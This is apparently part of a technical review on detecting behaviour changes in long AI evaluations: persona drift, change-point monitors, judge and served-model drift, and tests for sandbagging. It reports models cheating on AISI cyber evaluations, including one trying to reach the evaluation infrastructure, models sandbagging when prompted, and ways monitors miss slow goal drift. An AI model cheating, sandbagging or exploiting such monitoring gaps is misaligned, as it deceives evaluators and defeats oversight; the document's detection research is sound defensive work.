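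| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 (0.28 to 1.08) | 0.04 (−0.40 to 0.48) | 0.24 (−0.24 to 0.72) | 0.08 (−0.20 to 0.36) |
| 5 | 0.44 (0.04 to 0.84) | 0.04 (−0.40 to 0.48) | 0.64 (0.20 to 1.08) | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.16) |
| 25 | 0.64 (0.28 to 1.00) | 0.68 (0.20 to 1.12) | 0.80 (0.36 to 1.24) | −0.08 (−0.28 to 0.12) |
| 100 | 0.68 (0.36 to 1.04) | 0.72 (0.24 to 1.20) | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.40) | −0.24 (−0.48 to −0.04) |
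| 1,500 | 0.84 (0.48 to 1.24) | 0.60 (0.16 to 1.00) | 0.80 (0.32 to 1.28) | −0.12 (−0.32 to 0.08) |

Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at step 1, so a detector that monitored the session only from then on would have found little. Sonnet 4.6 came closest to an abrupt shift. Its gap rose by 0.64, about two standard errors, between steps 5 and 25 and stayed at 0.60 or above at every later position. Opus 4.1 showed no drift within 1,500 steps.

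Small samples can easily mislead here. In a pilot with one answer per question, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.60 at step 1 and seemed to have drifted. With 25 answers, the gap was 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The result for Opus 4.1 also depends on what the researchers measured, because a model can keep its persona while becoming worse at following a format. In another test, they told each model to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. Opus 4.1's typical response was about eight times as long after the real session as after the filler.

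Ding and colleagues then sampled 57 donated sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 5. Drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, by 0.04 points between the first and last thirds of a session. They also looked for shifts at 169 compactions, the points at which a coding tool replaces older conversation with a summary. The average change was −0.03 points, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.02.

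The size of the drift varies by model and by judge. Sonnet 5's average gap across the sessions was 0.17 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. In later tests on ten sessions with the main judge, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

In the main experiment, each model read a session that a Claude model had produced rather than one of its own, so these experiments don't show that an agent's own work changes it. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about the same drift, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context rather than a particular event. Drift stayed near zero on factual questions such as 7 times 8, so a large persona gap doesn't imply a drop in ability.

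### How small a shift can such questions detect?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examines how large a change has to be to stand out from noise. The study compares models before and after fine-tuning rather than different points in a run, but an evaluator could apply the same procedure to copies of a session.

Kaplan uses 30 questions to test whether a model declines to expand its own resources, and another 30 to test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Kaplan first runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Kaplan then creates shifts of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice and varying how much of the advice is subtly harmful.

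The null test showed no difference, as expected, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variability in the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would. The drift was concentrated in particular dispositions, so a single overall score could miss it.

Kaplan treats each question, rather than each wording of it, as an independent unit. This matters for the onset results above, where 25 answers came from only five questions. If the drift gaps for different wordings of one question have a correlation of 0.5, the 25 answers provide about as much information as eight independent ones. In that case, if the intervals in the table treat all 25 as independent, they should be about 1.7 times as wide. Sonnet 4.6's interval at step 25 would then include zero, and Sonnet 4.5's at step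 1 would barely include it.

One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers barely shifted until 90% of the training advice was harmful, although readings of its internal activations had moved steadily. Its answers also shifted steadily when reasoning was off. Some agents decide at each step how much to reason, so an existing disposition could surface partway through a run just because the agent started to reason less. Evaluators should record the amount of reasoning at each step and use the same setting whenever they question a copy of the session.

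### When a shift raises the score

A change in behaviour can also make an agent look more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber evaluations in which a model must find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. According to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

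In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This suggests that repeated failure can lead to cheating, although a single case can't show how often that happens.

Suppose a model can honestly pass 50% of the tasks in a 400-task evaluation, but at task 251 it finds a file with the answers and passes 80% from then on. Its score is 61%, 11 percentage points above its honest performance. As with leaked questions, the detector has to look for rises in the pass rate. If the evaluation is one long task, cheating can turn a fail into a pass, but there is only one score and so no sequence to test.

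AISI used a language model to review each run and label individual actions as cheating. The first labelled action is a natural estimate of when cheating began. The published results give the share of runs with a cheating attempt, not the step at which it occurred, so they don't show whether models usually cheat from the outset or only after honest attempts fail. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases.

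Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

### Predicting the next step

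Dubey's monitor learns to predict each step of a normal run and raises an alarm when its predictions are too far off for too long. It works as follows:

1. Record normal runs and convert each step into 43 numbers: 32 represent the text, 4 measure token uncertainty, and 7 describe the action, including its type, the time taken, the output length and any error.
2. Train an echo-state network to predict the next step. This is a recurrent neural network with random, fixed internal weights. Only its final linear layer needs fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds.
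3. After each new step, calculate how surprising it was:

   surprise = largest value of [(predicted − actual) / usual error]²

The usual error is measured on normal runs that the evaluator kept out of training. The monitor calculates surprise separately for text, uncertainty and actions, and averages it over several networks. It then standardises each surprise, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM) for that group of signals. It raises an alarm when any of the three sums crosses a threshold that only 5% of normal validation runs ever cross.

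This threshold controls false alarms over the whole run, but its accuracy depends on the number of reference runs. Dubey treats 15 normal runs as the minimum. With 15 runs, even a threshold set at their highest value would have a 1 in 16 chance of a false alarm on the next normal run, which is more than 5%.

In simulations where Dubey constructed the signals directly, the monitor detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. Its alarms came an average of 4.6 steps before the failure, but this does not measure how long after the problem began they came.

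Dubey also tested the monitor on real runs of small models, inserting failures at known points. Detection rates varied widely between nine sets of runs:

| Inserted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Repeated tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that included it |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

In four example runs, each with a different inserted failure, the alarm came one step after the failure began. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than picking runs at random. It often had too little time, because 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset. When at least nine steps remained, it caught 51% of failures.

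Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested missed slow changes of goal, because each step remained predictable from the last. The method is therefore better suited to abrupt shifts than to drift. It also misses numbers that are wrong but plausible.

Simple checks sometimes worked better than the monitor. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 normal runs (17%). A check that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60%, with no false alarms. Adding a check for missing tool calls raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Such checks need no reference runs, but someone has to know in advance what a correct run must contain.

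### Turning verifier scores into an alarm

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier that scores the run after every step. A low score could just mean that the task is hard or that the verifier tends to give low scores, so the method compares the scores so far with those from reference runs that succeeded and those that failed.

For each step, the evaluator trains a simple classifier to estimate the probability g that a run with these scores will succeed. If a share π of the reference runs succeeded, the evidence that the current run will fail is:

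M = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success after six steps. If half of the reference runs succeeded, M is 4, meaning these scores are four times as probable in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. If 80% of the reference runs succeeded, M is 16, because the scores have then lowered the chance of success from 80% instead of 50%.

If M were the exact ratio, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. But the classifiers only estimate the ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs they left out of classifier training. They record the highest M in each of these runs and choose a threshold near the top of these values, with a margin to allow for the limited sample.

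Given how Sadhuka and colleagues divide the permitted error, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts needs more than 450 runs to produce 116 successes, not counting the runs needed to train the classifiers.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths problems and factual questions. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, when the permitted false-alarm rate was 40%:

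| Method | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| E-process with a theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A rate of 40% would be far too high for most uses, but the table shows what each part of the method contributes. Calibrating the threshold controls false alarms, and comparing the whole sequence of scores with earlier runs recovers much of the lost power. On average, E-valuator halted failing runs after 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated score. Both are counted from the start of the run, because nobody had labelled the step where each run went wrong.

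Schirmer and colleagues tested whether safety monitoring needs the extra classifiers. Their simpler monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one calibrated threshold. They compared it with E-valuator on maths solutions, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single answers that a verifier checked word by word.

The two methods had roughly equal power. E-valuator detected more of the harmful conversations, while the simple threshold detected more of the harmful single answers. The threshold raised alarms earlier on average in all three settings, and on the maths problems it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. However, this average covers only the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

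The version of E-valuator with a theoretical threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on one of the two maths models, at the 5% and 10% levels, but the calibrated version did not. Schirmer and colleagues probably found a smaller benefit from the classifiers partly because they used different verifiers. Classifiers improve less on a single threshold when the verifier's score is already reliable.

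Both methods predict that a run will fail rather than detect changes in the agent's behaviour. They are likely to raise an alarm when an agent misunderstands its task at step 1 and carries on consistently, even though its behaviour never shifts, and to miss a shift when an agent changes its approach but still succeeds.

The experiments also used short runs. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step, using every score up to that point. At step 1,500, the classifier would have 1,500 inputs and could learn only from reference runs that lasted that long. The calibrated threshold would still limit false alarms, but the method could lose much of its power. An evaluator could instead score the run every 100 steps, though detection would be slower.

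### When the model or the task is new

Reference runs from one model can be useless for another. Dubey trained the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of normal runs and ranked failed runs above normal ones only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After Dubey retrained it on normal Llama runs, it ranked failed runs above normal ones 89% of the time.

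At a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of normal runs, even though the reference runs used the same temperature.

E-valuator's guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same population as the successful reference runs. A new model may solve problems in ways that the verifier scores low, and the method could then flag many of its successful runs. The same can happen on a new task if runs normally start with a long series of failed attempts. Even on familiar tasks, the limit on false alarms applies to all successful runs together, not to each type of task, so the false alarm rate could be 2% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones.

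Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by collecting reference runs from the new model itself, on the same kind of task and with the same tools and settings. This is expensive for long tasks, and someone still has to decide which runs went normally. If the only criterion is a pass on the final test, successful cheating will count as normal. The threshold will then rise, and the detector will miss one of the shifts that evaluators most want to find.

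## Finding out what caused an alarm

An alarm shows that the results changed but not why. In the running example, the drop from 80% to 50% after item 250 could come from a stricter scorer, a different model behind the endpoint, harder items, a growing context or deliberate underperformance. These causes would lead to different results when the evaluator rescores the stored answers, queries the model again or changes the order of the items.

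For these checks, the log should contain the full text of every answer, the time of each request, and the versions of the model, the scorer and the scoring prompt. An evaluator who kept only the passes and fails can't rescore the answers.

### The scorer

Many evaluators use a judge model to decide whether each answer passes. If the judge's provider updates it during the run, the pass rate can drop even though the answers are as good as before. For example, if the updated judge rejected three in eight of the answers it used to pass, the pass rate would fall from 80% to 50%.

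The evaluator can test whether an update to the judge caused the drop by rescoring the stored answers, without running the evaluated model again. The evaluator sends all 400 answers to one version of the judge, with one prompt and in random order. If an update caused the whole drop, both parts of the run will have the same pass rate, about 80% with the old judge or 50% with the new one. If the gap of 30 points remains, the update wasn't the cause. Either version of the judge will do, so the test still works if the provider has withdrawn the old one.

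A judge that hasn't changed can still misgrade one kind of item, so people should check a sample of the later failures. Automatic scorers need the same check. For example, a test suite may reject working code because a required package has become unavailable.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a judge as they happen. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator collects up to 200 anchor answers that people have already scored and records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. After every five new items, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tests whether the gap has moved from its original value. The evaluated model never answers the anchors again, so only a change in the judge can move the gap.

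Li compared this e-process with two other methods on streams of 1,200 items, using one dataset of assistant answers and one of summaries. One alternative was a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. It compares recent anchor scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. The other was a Page-Hinkley chart, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 streams without drift. The table shows false alarms on streams without drift, and how often each method detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge:

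| Method | False alarms (answers / summaries) | Switch detected (answers / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page-Hinkley chart | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Anchor e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The z-test fails because it is designed for a single look at the data but is applied repeatedly. The e-process stayed well below its permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, although each figure comes from only 60 streams.

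The e-process typically needed about 500 items to detect the new judge, which raised most scores by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered most scores by more than that, and detecting it took 370 items on the assistant answers and 205 on the summaries. Even 205 items is about half of a 400-item run. After an alarm, an evaluator can find out sooner whether the judge has changed by having it rescore all the anchors at once.

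Li also monitored the quality of the system's own answers and used the two alarms together to decide what had caused a change. The rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the quality alarm within a set number of items. With a window of 300 items, the effect of the stricter prompt was wrongly attributed to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in none on the summaries. In another test, Li used only 50 anchors, rescored one every 20 items and shortened the window to 50 items. The rule then attributed to the system 48 of 60 changes that were entirely due to the judge, because the quality alarm came long before the anchor alarm.

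If the judge and the system change together, the verdict is still "judge", so the evaluator has to rescore the stored answers to find out whether the system also got worse. The human scores can become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes.

### The served model

According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a provider can alter a served model by fine-tuning it, quantising it, distilling it into a smaller model or giving it a new system prompt. Evaluators can look for such changes by comparing the endpoint's current answers with answers they stored earlier.

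Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the model's calculations. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated queries, the results changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another.

One endpoint's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it gave two months earlier, while resampling predicted only 2.0%. On a 500-item test, that would be 168 changed results instead of 10, so the model or its setup had almost certainly changed. The expected rate has to come from the same endpoint, items and judge. The 25% median was also for TruthfulQA, so 33.6% would be much less remarkable for a typical endpoint.

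A comparison after the run may come too late, because a provider could switch to a lighter model at busy times and then switch back. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check cheap enough to repeat throughout a run. It sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. Because these values vary between identical requests, the check averages them over several requests and compares two periods with a permutation test. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

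Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years. That rate, roughly 0.3% per endpoint per day, is close to the 0.4% in the study of 93 endpoints described at the start. A change of model therefore remains an unlikely cause of an alarm in a short run.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) fingerprint endpoints that return only text by sending 800 short requests (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). In their controlled tests, the first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or quantisation. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. In December 2025, their monitor raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had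 moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

Some endpoints vary too much for this to work. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Moonshot's Kimi K2 model in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint raised none. An alarm near item 250 would mean little on the DeepInfra endpoint.

Even a real change to the model may not have caused the drop. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would rarely lower the pass rate by 30 percentage points. If the old version is still available, the evaluator can run items 251 to 400 on both versions under the same conditions. Pass rates of 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one would be strong evidence that the update caused the drop.

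### The items and their order

The evaluator can separate several other causes with two reruns, one in the original order and one with items 251 to 400 moved to the front. The table shows what each cause predicts in the running example:

| Cause of the original drop | Rerun in the same order | Rerun with items 251–400 first |
|---|---|---|
| Items 251–400 are harder for this model | 80%, then 50% after 250 items | 50%, then 80% after 150 items |
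| Performance falls after a certain position | 80%, then 50% after 250 items | 80%, then 50% after 250 items |
| Item 251 disrupts everything after it | 80%, then 50% after 250 items | 50% throughout |
| A temporary fault | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |
| A permanent change in the served model | 50% throughout | 50% throughout |

When the later items come first, the model will pass about 75 of the 150 if those items are harder, and about 120 if their position caused the drop. Random variation in these counts is only about five or six passes, so a single rerun of each kind is informative.

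One item can disrupt the rest, or performance can fall with position, only if the run has a growing context or a persistent environment. In those formats, the evaluator should measure position in tokens as well as items. If performance falls once the context reaches 100,000 tokens, and items 251 to 400 are unusually long, moving them to the front will make the drop occur after fewer items. Behaviour that drifts over a long session would also stay at the same position when the items are reordered. Replaying the later items in fresh contexts can confirm that the context is responsible.

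Causes can overlap. Suppose the later items are somewhat harder and performance also declines with position. Moving those items to the front might raise their pass rate from 50% to 65%, which would match none of the rows exactly. The steps of an agent's task also can't be reordered.

If the drop follows the items, the model may be unable to solve them, or it may be failing them on purpose. Neither rerun can distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same results.

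### Wording that reveals a test

The later items may come from another source and be worded more obviously like test questions. A model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test could then change at item 251, even if the questions are no harder.

One experiment tested whether wording can have this effect, using 200 biosecurity questions in two versions. The formal version read like an exam question, and the casual one like a message from an ordinary user, with informal spelling and punctuation. A system prompt told three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly whenever a question looked like part of an AI lab's testing. Their accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal questions than on the casual ones. Without the system prompt, the wording made little difference. With the prompt, adding a note to the casual questions saying they were part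 of an evaluation also lowered accuracy by at least 50%.

The models could therefore recognise formal wording and act on it, but they did so because the prompt told them to sandbag. The experiment doesn't show that any model would do this without being told to, or that the difference would be as large if it did. The accuracy figures also leave out questions that a model refused to answer, so the figures for the two versions may not cover exactly the same questions.

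In the running example, the evaluator would write casual versions of items from both parts of the run. If the casual wording raises the pass rate on items 251 to 400 from 50% to 80% but leaves the earlier items at 80%, something about the original wording of the later items lowered the score. That wording may simply have been confusing, so the evaluator should also give both versions to other models. If the other models improve just as much, unclear wording is the more plausible explanation.

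### Deliberate underperformance or inability

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. On two-option questions, someone who remembers nothing will be right about half the time. A score well below half suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

On 150 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random passes 37.5 on average, and passes 28 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A lower score would be evidence that the model can identify the right answers. But the evaluator should check the answer key first. If the key is one letter off for all of them, an honest model that knows 80% of the answers passes only about 7% of the questions.

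The test can't explain the drop in the running example, because the score of 50% is still twice the chance rate for four options. A model could hide an ability by scoring like a weaker model, without ever falling below chance. Below-chance scores are rare even among people who fake impairments.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model was instructed to underperform deliberately and answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the chance rate of 10%.

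Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction, giving their usual answers to 61% to 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama did change its behaviour, but it concentrated its answers on the middle letters, with 32% on E and 26% on F. Cacioli's explanation is that "deliberately underperform" doesn't specify how. A model can comply by favouring certain letters, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. When told more specifically to pick the least likely answer, Qwen and Phi scored as low as 2.4% and 3%, so they were able to avoid correct answers. Llama still scored above 10%.

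The order of the benchmark's options could have caused this crowding. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E for 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it. Its accuracy was 72% when E was correct and 4% when A was correct, compared with its normal 38%.

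Cacioli measures the crowding with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. The instruction to underperform lowered Llama's entropy from 0.97 to 0.68. But the letter preference held only on average. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on 37% of questions, below the 50% criterion Cacioli had set in advance for answers that follow position.

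An evaluator could compare which answer letters the model chose before and after an estimated change-point. If a model chose E for 10% of the first 250 ten-option questions and 50% of the last 150, it would have chosen E 75 times in the last part instead of about 15. The evaluator would need to rule out a stretch in which E was usually correct, and even then the excess of E answers wouldn't prove that the model was underperforming on purpose. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two 8-billion-parameter Llama models a prompt that specified the answer format but contained no question. Both always chose I. A serving fault that cut off the question might therefore produce the same pattern as sandbagging.

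A second check is whether the model still does better on easier questions. In the same study, both models concentrated their answers on certain options when told to underperform, but still did better on questions that were normally easy for them. When told to work out the right answer and then choose another, they chose option I in 99.9% and 87.4% of their answers, and question difficulty no longer had a meaningful effect on their accuracy. The two checks agreed for only three of the six types of instruction, so neither can replace the other.

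All these results come from small models that followed explicit instructions. A more capable model could avoid correct answers without favouring any letter. Nobody has measured how often the letter check would flag honest models under other kinds of pressure.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) takes a more theoretical approach, simulating an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous behaviour. On each test the agent chooses one of five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4, where higher scores mean more danger. If its total score reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can then take its most dangerous action freely. An agent whose goal is a high lifetime score therefore has a reason to choose less dangerous actions during the tests.

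The statistical test compares two explanations of the scores:

likelihood ratio = P(scores if the agent is incompetent) / P(scores if it is sandbagging)

Here an incompetent agent always takes the least dangerous action, and a sandbagging agent follows the best strategy for getting released. On a test where the sandbagging agent would take its most dangerous action, it has a 75% chance of scoring 90 and the incompetent agent has a 1% chance, so that score is 75 times as probable under sandbagging. The statistical test uses sandbagging as the default hypothesis and clears the agent only if the probability of its scores under incompetence, divided by their probability under sandbagging, is high enough.

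With a lenient limit of 1,000 points, the best strategy is to take the most dangerous action for about 5 to 10 tests and then switch mainly to safer ones. After eight tests the agent would have about 630 points, leaving fewer than 9 per test for the remaining 42. A change-point test should easily detect a drop that large if it includes splits near the start of the run.

The likelihood-ratio test separated sandbagging from incompetence almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, but it was almost useless with a limit of 100, even when the agent expected only 100 steps of freedom after release. A single score of 90 would use up most of the lower limit, so the sandbagging agent has to act like the incompetent one from the first test. Dyer and colleagues suggest making agents believe that the limit is more lenient than it is.

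These results come only from simulations in which the researchers knew the probability of every score under both explanations. Someone evaluating a real model would have to guess the model's goals, its other options and what it believes about the consequences of the test. Dyer and colleagues also point out that a capable agent might anticipate the test and sandbag differently.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did not reliably separate underperforming models from benign ones.

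### Causes and checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Rescore all stored answers with one version; rescore anchor answers | The gap between the two parts disappears; scores for the anchors move |
| The scorer is wrong about some items | Have people review the later failures | Correct answers marked as failures |
| The served model changed | Compare with reference answers; run the later items on the old and new versions | More disagreement than repeat queries produce; only the new version does badly |
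| The later items are harder for this model | Move them to the front | The low pass rate moves with them |
| Performance falls with position | Move the later items to the front; replay them in fresh contexts | The drop stays at the same position; the fresh answers do better |
| One item disrupted the rest | Move that item to the front | The pass rate is low from the start |
| A temporary fault | Repeat the run in the same order | The drop disappears |
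| The wording revealed a test | Reword items from both parts; repeat with other models | Only the later items improve, and only for this model |
| Deliberate underperformance | Test for scores below chance; compare answer letters before and after the drop | A score below chance with a correct key, or crowded letters with no other explanation; normal results don't rule it out |
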